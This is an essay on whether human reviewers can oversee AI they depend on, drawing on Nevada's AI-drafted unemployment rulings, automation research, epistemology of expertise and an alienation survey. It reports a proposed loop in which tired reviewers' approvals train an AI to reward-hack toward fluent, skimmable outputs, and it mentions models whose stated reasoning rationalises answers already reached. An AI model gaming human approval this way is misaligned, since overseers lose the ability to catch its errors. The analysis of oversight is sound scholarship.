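# Can human overseers stay engaged when they depend on the AI they supervise?

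## What an overseer needs and how dependence on the AI threatens it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system's work and step in when it is wrong or harmful. An overseer, or reviewer, can approve, change or reject the system's output. European law requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) ask users to approve the agents' actions along the way. This practice assumes that someone who no longer does the work can still judge it. Researchers who studied factories and cockpits doubted this decades ago. AI gives more reason for doubt, because reviewers often cannot check a system's output without help from the same system. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when a person has to believe something on another's word because she cannot check the grounds for it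 herself.

### A referee who signs what the AI drafts

When somebody appeals a decision about benefits, a referee in Nevada's unemployment office holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In 2026 the office prepared to hand the drafting to a tool that Google runs. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reads the hearing record, the documents and the relevant law and can draft a ruling in five minutes. The referee then spends 10 to 30 minutes reviewing the draft and signs it. Without the tool, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

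The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in nine cases out of ten, though officials want a somewhat higher rate. At nine in ten, a referee would on average find one wrong decision in every ten drafts. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director said that the tool no longer made either mistake.

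The referee will notice that a draft cites the wrong law only if she knows the statutes well enough for the citation to look odd, or if she looks it up. A missing document is harder to spot, because a draft that leaves out a payslip reads as smoothly as one that considers it. She will notice only if she remembers the payslip from the hearing or goes back to the file. That takes time and motivation, and it helps only if her correction takes effect. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* quotes a legal aid attorney who pointed out that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own on questions of fact, so a factual error that she misses may survive an appeal to the court.

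### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight in terms of needs like these. In their view, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some action open to her would avert it (causal power), she knows that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), she can decide on that action and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

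A reviewer loses causal power when she loses authority. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the human's input by default. The Nevada referee has causal power on paper. In its 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation promises that referees keep full authority over every decision.

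Epistemic access depends on understanding and skill. The reviewer needs to know only enough to recognise the risk and the remedy. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer may see a payslip in the file, for example, but not realise that it changes the claimant's eligibility. An experiment with programmers suggests how much skill matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced "silent" defects, which are errors that pass the automatic checks. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced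 programmers took part, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

Attention is the part of self-control that reviewers usually lose. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of driverless cars as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, no matter how knowledgeable the person is or how good the controls are.

An overseer can lack fitting intentions because of malice, but loss of motivation is the more common danger. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that in Nevada, a referee who agrees with the AI's draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but under this process only referees who disagree face extra work and scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues foresee that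 people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they cannot explain the override well.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A referee who lacks the knowledge or power to correct a draft is therefore not fully morally responsible for it, even if she signs it. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control.

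The definition is deliberately open about how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things of their overseers. The number of conditions isn't fixed either. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a 2025 seminar of specialists adopted all four, while a talk at the same seminar listed three, with "control and power" as a single condition. The longer list is more useful for diagnosing problems in a real office, because an employer can remove authority by changing the rules, whereas attention fades without anyone deciding that it should.

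### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation can weaken both the understanding and the attention that an overseer needs. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about process plants and flight decks. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates every task he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and has to check that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

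Operators need skill to take over, and they built that skill by running the plant by hand, a job the machine now does. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator brings the output smoothly to its new value with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. She argues that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also get worse at diagnosing problems, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only when they use it often. They gain this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.

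When something goes wrong, the operator has to step in and take unusual actions, so he ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has left him less skilled, and his own clumsy corrections add to his workload. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators on manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get that feel, but an operator who has been monitoring an automated plant and must act at once doesn't have that time.

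Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the decision. Bainbridge says the human monitor then has "an impossible task", because they have no sound basis for rejecting what the computer decides.

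Some of this applies poorly to the benefits office. The referee reads a document and can stop to think, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare signals and is little evidence about reading. Bainbridge's point about practice does apply, because a referee who no longer weighs evidence and writes out reasons loses the practice that taught her what a ruling should contain.

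The loss of skill appears with a delay, which makes it easy to miss. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An agency that introduces an AI tool today has reviewers who learned by writing rulings themselves, so it can infer little from their good performance about the people it will hire in five years. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation lists helping new staff learn the job as a benefit of its tool.

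This can happen even when managers are careful. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and decides how much practice to pay for. When its automatic checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, the best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. But when it first fails, the organisation that relied on it catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. Retraining then closes most of the gap within ten periods.

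The numbers show that a reasonable employer can end up with an unprepared staff, but they follow from assumed values and don't predict what will happen in a particular workplace. For evidence of observed losses, Gan and Gan cite aviation and a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI after it had become routine. They concede that neither isolates the cause.

### When careless approvals become training data

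An overseer's lapses might change the design of the AI, whereas the plant operator's lapses did not change the design of the machine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they describe how the degraded overseer could then degrade the AI.

Their argument begins with the workload of a person using an AI agent, who pursues her own goal and supervises the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, she stops looking closely at what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She also gets less practice at seeking evidence and weighing alternatives, so she becomes worse at both.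 People who are new to a field may never learn these skills.

A feedback loop can form because developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. A tired reviewer approves a weak plan because it reads fluently, where an alert one would withhold approval. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make later reviewers even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval, which is easy to count, is not a reliable sign that an action was correct and well scrutinised. AI researchers use the term reward hacking for a system that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, which here is the reviewer's inattention.

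The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation expects a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions and feedback refine the AI, which then supports them better. That depends on how carefully the referees read the AI's drafts. If they sign wrong drafts and the agency treats a signature as proof of a correct ruling, the errors will enter the training data and the AI's measured accuracy will go up.

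Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential one. They have evidence for some of its parts, such as research in which users preferred models that flattered them, but they do not show the full loop occurring in any deployed system. The claim about the overseer's own decline is better supported because decades of research on automation back it, though some of the newer evidence is indirect, such as programmers' self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays.

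They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user must authorise its plan as it unfolds. The work does differ in this way, but that does not settle how much practice might help. In another reply, they observe that developers are moving towards AI-generated feedback, and take this as a further reason not to count on human feedback as a corrective. But this shift would also weaken the loop, since fewer human approvals would reach the training data, though it would not stop the reviewer's skill from fading.

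### Depending, deferring, losing skill and feeling detached

Several problems can make oversight fail. They often occur together, and one can cause another, but a reviewer may have only one of them. Accounts of failing oversight tend to conflate them.

A referee can depend on the AI and still do her job well. Suppose a claimant submits letters in a language she does not read, and the AI translates them. She knows she cannot check the translation, so she asks an interpreter to check the passage that will decide the case. She has not lost a skill by relying on the AI, because she could never read the language, and she still regards the ruling as her own.

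Deference can affect even overseers who are able to check the AI's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a referee with twenty years' experience might sign a draft that ignores the payslip in the open file because the last fifty drafts were sound. Reliable systems encourage this because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, it is rational to attend to other things when a system performs well. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

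Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now exercises it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and asks when she loses her feel for a strategic omission. People can lose a skill without becoming too trusting of the machine. An operator who is out of practice at manual control can still read a gauge that bypasses the computer, see the temperature climbing and call the supervisor. He has independent evidence, distrusts the controller and cares about the result. But he can't bring the temperature down smoothly himself, and nobody will find that out while the automation is running.

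Detachment concerns the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome oneself. Psychologists can measure it indirectly, because people tend to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an experiment in which participants in a flight simulator resolved conflicts between aircraft at four levels of automation, then estimated the time between pressing a button and seeing the result. Their estimates grew longer as automation increased, which indicates a weaker sense of agency. Skills decay slowly, so skill loss cannot explain a change that follows the automation setting. Researchers in public administration use questionnaires to study a related estrangement called policy alienation.

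Detached overseers may be fully competent. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. The operators could evidently run the process themselves and were not deferring to the machine, but they seem to have objected to monitoring it.

Overseers can also keep feeling in control after they have lost it. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* points to growing evidence that automation can strengthen people's sense of agency when it improves their performance and keeps them continuously active, at least until it takes over too much. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested were also often confident when they were wrong. They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or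 five out of five.

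## Working out what a reviewer can check without the AI

An independent check tests an AI's output without relying on the AI that produced it. For example, a referee can ask an interpreter to check one passage of an AI's translation, but she can't do this for every sentence. People believe most things on somebody else's word, and philosophers have studied when that is reasonable. They mostly considered patients relying on doctors, or jurors relying on expert witnesses, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a person whose job is to overrule the expert.

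### Believing an expert and supervising one

Suppose a doctor has evidence about the cause of a patient's irregular heartbeat. The patient has none, but she has good reason to think the doctor did the work needed to find out. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this makes her belief rational, even if she could not carry out the tests, judge their quality or understand how they support the diagnosis. Someone who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would do worse, because she would not have time to examine all the evidence and would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

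The patient's reasons concern the doctor, though, and not her own heart, so Hardwig concludes that they are not evidence for the diagnosis. He argues that learning that the doctor has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the diagnosis, and that a chain of people who rely on each other must end with somebody who has the evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and argues that people who believe on testimony do have evidence. This disagreement doesn't matter for oversight, because Hardwig needs only the weaker point that the patient's reasons depend on the doctor's.

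That weaker point is already a problem for a supervisor. An agency that asks a referee to review an AI's draft wants her signature to strengthen the case for the ruling. If she signs because the tool is usually right, her signature only repeats the tool's verdict. Hardwig's layman may also raise objections, but he must let the expert decide whether they are sound. A patient can follow that rule, but a supervisor who did so would put each of her doubts to the AI and accept its answer.

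Hardwig allows that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if he has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. The layman can also ask a second expert about the first, though he then depends on two experts instead of one.

The referee heard the witnesses and knows the unemployment statutes, but she may be a layman about a medical report in the same file, and she may lack the time for a 300-page exhibit. Hardwig found the same mixture within science. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Each was an expert on part of the work and took the rest on trust. A reviewer therefore needs to know which claims in the draft she depends on the AI for, not just whether she depends on it.

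### Which tests of an expert work on an AI

Hardwig gives laypeople little help in telling good experts from bad ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can do better and lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records. He had in mind a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. Some of this evidence is harder to use for a reviewer who has a single draft and no rival expert's view to compare it with.

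An expert's arguments are the first thing a reviewer can examine. Much of what they contain is "esoteric" in Goldman's terms, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She can still notice if one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness gives them too. They are close to worthless as evidence when they come from a language model, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A model's account of its own reasoning is not much more reliable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' written reasoning was a plausible explanation for an answer that was already settled. An explanation helps the reviewer mainly when it points to something she can look up, such as a cited page.

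Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman uses probability theory to prove that a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence for his opinion. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who would agree equally often either way a "non-discriminating reflector". The same AI asked twice may be one, and so may another AI with similar training, depending on how far their errors overlap. The reviewer can become one too. But Goldman does not require complete independence. Someone who hears the expert's reasons, thinks of rebuttals the expert never considered and tests them has added something. A referee can therefore start from the AI's draft and still contribute.

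The nearest equivalent to credentials is an evaluation by people who know the field. Nevada, for example, requires that state workers judge nine in ten of the tool's decisions correct. That test is informative if the workers reach their own view of each case without the tool, and if the test cases resemble later ones.

Checking for bias works somewhat differently with an AI than with a human expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the work sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the work sponsored by drug companies. The financial interest in an AI's results belongs to the company selling it, so accuracy figures deserve more weight when they come from someone other than that company.

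Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Even a novice can score some of an expert's answers, because some claims that only an expert can make in advance are easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Benefits decisions can rarely be checked this way, because no later event reveals whether a worker missed his shifts through his own fault. Appeals expose some mistakes, but only when somebody appeals. An agency that wants a track record has to create one, for example by having referees decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts.

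Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems rarely give the warning signs that people learn to read on other equipment. For example, a radiologist who sees that a patient has failed to hold his breath during an MRI scan can pause the scan. The user of an AI often knows how accurate the system is on average but has no sign when a particular output is bad, even if the system's overall record is excellent.

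### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the tool has a good record, but the referee has read the same file and leans against its conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how much her own view should count.

On the preemption view, the referee's own view should not count at all. Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them". She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The main argument for preemption is that it improves accuracy. Suppose the tool is right in 95 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the referee in 85 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5 percent of cases, and the tool will be right in 77 percent of those disagreements. If the referee always follows her own view, her accuracy will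 be ten percentage points lower than if she always follows the tool. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, likewise argues that laypeople should not use their own subject-matter reasons when they have expert testimony.

Critics reply that the view requires people to give up too much. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that it has odd results even when a person already agrees with the authority, because she must then stop basing her belief on her own good reasons. This would be especially strange for a referee, who has to sign a ruling that gives reasons. Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), denying both that we should always replace our reasons and that we should always add to them.

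On the total evidence view, the authority's verdict is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. Lange (2025) applies this view to AI systems in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He accepts that some of them may qualify as authorities, but thinks preemption is riskier with an AI than with a human expert. A user who knows a system performs very well may assume its output already reflects whatever she knows. And if the system is opaque and gives no reasons, she abandons her own reasons without getting any to replace them.

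Lange's rule is to defer by default and to withhold or revisit deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

This gives him an argument for human oversight that does not rely on accountability or any other moral value. Somebody has to notice when one of these circumstances holds, or decisions will be less accurate.

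Buijsman and colleagues describe a case that fits the last circumstance. NarxCare predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. It screens the patient's medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet, but it does not process the evidence that they were for the pet. A doctor who has heard that the patient's dog is sick has information that the system doesn't use, so she can be right to overrule it even if it analyzes purchase histories far better than she does.

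The total evidence view is weaker when the AI is the better judge and both have seen the same evidence. As the 77 percent figure shows, a reviewer who gives her own reading too much weight will make the decisions worse. She also has no obvious way to tell how much is too much. Lange's rule avoids most of this danger because it requires her to defer unless one of the exceptions applies, but that makes it close to preemption with exceptions. In a routine case where she finds none, she signs, as Zagzebski would advise.

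The disagreement is therefore narrower in practice than in principle. A reviewer who has information the AI lacked has a good reason to overrule it. If the reviewer has only reached a different conclusion from the same documents, that is a much weaker reason to overrule the AI, but a good reason to look again.

Lange also claims that his rule protects expertise, since experts must stay active enough to spot the exceptions. That seems optimistic, because the rule is only an instruction, and Bainbridge's operators were also instructed to stay alert. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his requirements for an authority.

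### Nobody can answer for an opaque system

Accuracy may not be the only thing that makes dependence acceptable. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from a view, shared by many philosophers of science, that scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check. They manage this by trusting one another, within limits set by training, documentation and peer review. Trust in this sense is more than reliance because it can be betrayed. A colleague who fakes data betrays those who trusted her, but a climbing rope that snaps does not betray the climber who relied on it. On this view, scientists may rely on instruments they do not understand, as long as somebody understands those instruments and takes responsibility for them.

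Many AI systems break this arrangement. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if people, given their natural limits, could never know everything relevant about how it works. Koskinen argues that many AI systems now in use are opaque in this sense, to their developers as much as to their users. She describes a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that makes image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. The patch's designers could not fully explain why it works. No one can take full and informed responsibility for a system's results without being able to know how it reaches them.

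Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose account Koskinen examines, reply that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They can show this through validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this is how scientists work, but objects that their account ignores responsibility. Marchal and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI that reliably behaves in an honest and careful way does the job of a trustworthy person, whatever its internal states. They also want the AI to state its claims in a form that others could prove wrong.

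Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a reason to resist both replies. People can get correct answers from a reliable source without understanding why they are correct. Those who settle for that understand less and become less able to do their professional duties.

In a benefits office, the replies that appeal to reliability answer about half of Koskinen's objection. An evaluator can vouch for a narrow claim, such as that the tool agreed with independent referees in 95 percent of 500 old appeals. It makes sense to speak of trusting her, because she could lie about that figure or be careless with it. Nobody can vouch in the same way for the computation behind today's draft. The referee's signature fills that gap only for the claims she was able to test, though it appears to cover the whole draft. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of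 AI systems that do scientific research, makes the similar point that an unvalidated result is most likely to pass as human-verified at the handover from machine to human, unless somebody has audited the human check.

### Sorting the claims in a draft

Supervising is sometimes much easier than doing the work, as when a student checks the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, argues that oversight takes little effort only where such a limited check exists, and that elsewhere the checker needs all the competence of the person who does the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that verification depends on having reference information to compare the output with.

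A reviewer can split the AI's output into separate claims and ask what she would compare each one with if the AI were switched off. She can check some claims directly against evidence she has and understands, and others through a person, a record or an ordinary tool that does not rely on the AI. She can check the rest only by asking the AI.

Here is an invented case. A warehouse dismissed a worker who had missed three shifts, and the agency refused him benefits on grounds of misconduct. He appealed, saying that he had phoned in sick each time. The AI's draft upholds the refusal and makes these claims:

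| Claim in the draft | What the referee can compare it with | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer sent a written warning on 3 March | The letter in the file | Directly |
| The statute bars benefits after dismissal for misconduct | The official text | Directly |
| The claimant gave evasive answers about the calls | Her memory of the hearing, and the recording | Directly |
| A doctor's note in Spanish does not say that he was unfit for work | An interpreter's reading | By another route |
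| The employer's log of 4,000 calls shows none from him | An ordinary text search of the log | By another route |
| No other document bears on the case | The list of exhibits, and what each party says it submitted | By another route, in part |
| Referees have upheld most similar refusals | Nothing, since the draft names no cases | Only by asking the AI |

The referee starts with the claims that could change the result. If the worker did call in, the finding of misconduct may no longer hold, so the call log matters more than the date of the warning letter. She searches the log for his number and finds nothing, as the draft says. But she remembers him saying at the hearing that his phone was broken and he had borrowed his sister's. She searches for his sister's number and finds three calls, one before each missed shift. The draft was right that his own number wasn't in the log, but it was misleading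 about whether he had called in.

The claim about similar refusals needs a different check. If the reviewer asks the AI whether it is sure, she will just get another fluent paragraph. She can instead ask for the case numbers, then pull those rulings and read them, so that the AI helps her find evidence but she doesn't have to take its word for what the evidence shows. AI critics, which look for faults in another system's work, can help in the same way if they direct her to something she can inspect. If no case numbers turn up, she should delete the sentence. If the result depends on the claim, she should not approve the draft until someone with access to past rulings has looked into it.

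To find omissions, such as an overlooked payslip, the referee has to work in the other direction, from the file to the draft, and check whether the ruling accounts for each exhibit. The exhibit list helps, but it won't show her that page 212 of an exhibit contradicts page 3, which is why the entry in the table is "in part".

How a claim is sorted depends on who the reviewer is and how much time she has. Goldman similarly says that a claim is esoteric only from a certain standpoint. A referee who reads Spanish can check the doctor's note directly. If a claim would take a day to check and the referee has ten minutes, it belongs with the claims she can check only by asking the AI. Many reviewers are short of time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, which engineers then approve, and warns that verification is already falling behind output.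 An agency that sorts the claims in a few dozen typical drafts will find out how much of its referees' work is checking and how much is trusting the tool.

### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how good the AI is, what share of its wrong outputs the reviewer rejects (her catch rate), and what share of its good outputs she rejects.

Suppose that 95 percent of drafts are correct. A careful reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good drafts. A hasty one catches 10 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the good drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, 9,500 are correct and 500 are wrong, and the two reviewers approve the following:

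| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts approved | 9,025 | 9,405 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 200 | 450 |
| All drafts approved | 9,225 | 9,855 |
| Share of approved drafts that are correct | 97.8% | 95.4% |

Before review, a draft has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. A careful reviewer's approval lowers this to about 1 in 46, and a hasty reviewer's to about 1 in 22. If the tool only met the nine-in-ten accuracy in Nevada's contract, careful approval would lower the chance of error from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 22, and hasty approval to about 1 in 11.

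The reason is the one Goldman gave for the guru's followers. The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how much more often she approves correct drafts than wrong ones. The careful reviewer approves 95 percent of correct drafts and 40 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.4. The hasty reviewer approves 99 and 90 percent, a ratio of 1.1. At a ratio of 1, the reviewer is a non-discriminating reflector, and her approval is no evidence that a draft is correct. A reviewer who rejected one draft in ten at random would also have a ratio of 1. Her managers might take the rejections as proof that she was paying attention, but the drafts she approved would still be correct only 95 percent of the time.

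Sorting the claims helps show the highest catch rate a referee could reach. Suppose 40 percent of the tool's errors are in claims that she can check only by asking the tool, and the tool repeats the error when she asks. If she has no other reason to reject those drafts, her catch rate cannot rise above 60 percent. More care, time or training would raise that limit only if it gave her another way to check those claims.

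Rejections need the same scrutiny as approvals. The careful reviewer rejects 775 drafts, of which 475 were correct, because far more drafts are correct than incorrect. If each rejection automatically reversed a yes-or-no decision, only 93.3 percent of the final decisions would be right, which is fewer than if no one reviewed the drafts. If each rejection instead led to a fresh examination that always found the right answer, 98 percent would be right. Real examinations will fall short of that, but the gap between the two figures is a strong argument for re-examining the case whenever a reviewer rejects a draft.

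## Measuring whether reviewers feel powerless or see no point in the work

An approval is worth little unless the reviewer checks carefully. She has less reason to do so if she thinks she cannot change the outcome or that nobody benefits from her checking. Approval figures do not reveal these beliefs. Public administration researchers have a questionnaire that measures similar beliefs among psychiatrists, midwives and other professionals who must carry out government policies. It was not written with AI in mind, but an office can adapt it with care.

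### From Marx's workers to public professionals

Karl Marx considered workers alienated if they did not own what they made or the means of making it. Later sociologists mostly studied how work feels to the worker. Melvin Seeman's *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959) distinguished five meanings of the term: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. In Seeman's sense, a person is powerless if he expects that his behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes he wants. His situation is meaningless if he does not understand the events he takes part in.

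In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky applied the idea to front-line public services. He argued that the work is alienating by definition, partly because staff handle only a segment of the product and cannot control the pace. A referee who reviews a draft ruling handles a smaller segment of the work than one who writes the ruling.

Tummers (2012), in *Policy alienation of public professionals*, turned this tradition into a scale. Policy alienation is a professional's psychological disconnection from a policy that he or she has to carry out. Tummers kept two of Seeman's meanings and divided them into five parts:

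- **Strategic powerlessness** is the sense of having no influence over the content of the policy. Referees might feel it if nobody consulted them before the state decided to have an AI draft rulings.
- **Tactical powerlessness** is the sense of having no influence over how one's own organisation puts the policy into practice, such as how many drafts a referee must review in a day.
- **Operational powerlessness** is the sense of having no freedom while applying the policy to a case.
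- **Societal meaninglessness** is the sense that the policy does nothing for goals that matter to society.
- **Client meaninglessness** is the sense that applying the policy does nothing for one's own clients.

Seeman used "meaninglessness" to mean a lack of understanding, while Tummers's questions measure whether people think a policy is useful. A referee who has no idea how the AI reached its draft, but thinks the drafts help claimants, would score low on Tummers's measure of meaninglessness. An office that also wants to know whether its reviewers understand the tool has to ask them separately.

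### How Tummers tested the scale

Tummers needed a policy that many professionals disliked. In 2008 the Netherlands was changing how it paid for mental healthcare. Psychologists and psychiatrists had earned more by holding more sessions with a patient, but the new policy set a standard rate for each disorder, such as mild depression. In an earlier survey, about 90 percent of these professionals wanted the government to abandon the policy.

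Tummers wrote ten statements for each part of the scale, to be answered on five points from disagreement to agreement. He reviewed them with 21 experts, including scholars of alienation, survey methodologists and mental healthcare workers, and kept the six best for each part. He then sent the questionnaire to 1,800 professionals and received 478 responses. When asked why they had not responded, most of the others said they did not work with the new system.

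Tummers used a statistical analysis to find which statements people tended to answer alike, and dropped several that fitted badly. For the remaining groups of statements, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer statements meant to capture the same thing, ranged from .74 for strategic powerlessness to .91 for client meaninglessness and two of the societal goals. Researchers usually want at least .70. A high alpha shows that the statements belong together, but they could all be measuring something else, such as general dissatisfaction.

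Tummers therefore checked whether the scores were related to other attitudes as theory predicts. Policy alienation correlated at -.59 with willingness to help introduce the new payment system and at -.18 with job satisfaction. Squaring these correlations shows that alienation shared about 35 percent of its variation with willingness and 3 percent with satisfaction. The difference makes sense because people can hate a payment system and still enjoy treating patients.

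Meaninglessness was more closely related to willingness than powerlessness was (-.60 against -.38). Tummers suggests that professionals may care more about seeing the logic of a policy than about having a say in it. If that holds for AI review, learning that their corrections had spared claimants a wrong ruling would motivate referees more than a seat on a committee would. But the result could also arise because the questions about meaninglessness and willingness partly measure the same opinion, since someone who thinks a policy is useless will say that she doesn't want to spend time on it. And because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot show which attitude came first.

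### A five-question version and a scale for the whole job

The published scale is a template with 23 statements: three on strategic, six on tactical and six on operational powerlessness, and four each on societal and client meaninglessness. Users replace "the policy", "professionals" and "clients" with terms that fit their workplace. The four statements on societal meaninglessness refer to a single goal, so a policy with several goals needs four statements for each goal.

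Van Engen (2017) offers a five-statement version in *Developing a short measure of general policy alienation*. She tested it on three samples of Dutch teachers and school leaders, with 1,183, 354 and 933 respondents, and found reliabilities of .70, .78 and .77. The short version predicted respondents' willingness to carry out policies about as well as the long one (-.17 against -.22), though neither predicted it strongly.

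The short version is a poor choice for an office that wants to know what to fix. It asks about government policy in general, so a referee who is tired of reforms could score high even if she likes the drafting tool. It also leaves out tactical powerlessness, because Van Engen wanted to separate people's views of government from the influence of their own organisation. That influence is what a manager can most easily change. Van Engen recommends the long version for studying the causes and consequences of alienation.

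A general staff survey is no substitute either. In *The effects of work alienation and policy alienation on behavior*, Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015) surveyed 790 Dutch midwives about their alienation from their job as a whole and from one policy, an ultrasound scan at about twenty weeks of pregnancy. Some midwives had reason to dislike the policy, because a gynaecologist often takes over the care when the scan reveals a problem. The two kinds of alienation were almost unrelated. Only one of the four correlations between them was statistically significant, and its value was .09.

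Midwives who felt alienated from their job put in less effort and were more inclined to leave, while those who felt alienated from the ultrasound policy supported it less and were less willing to carry it out. Meaninglessness again mattered more than powerlessness. By analogy, referees in a benefits office could be happy in their jobs but see no point in reviewing drafts, and the office's annual satisfaction survey would miss the problem.

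### Rewording the questions for AI review

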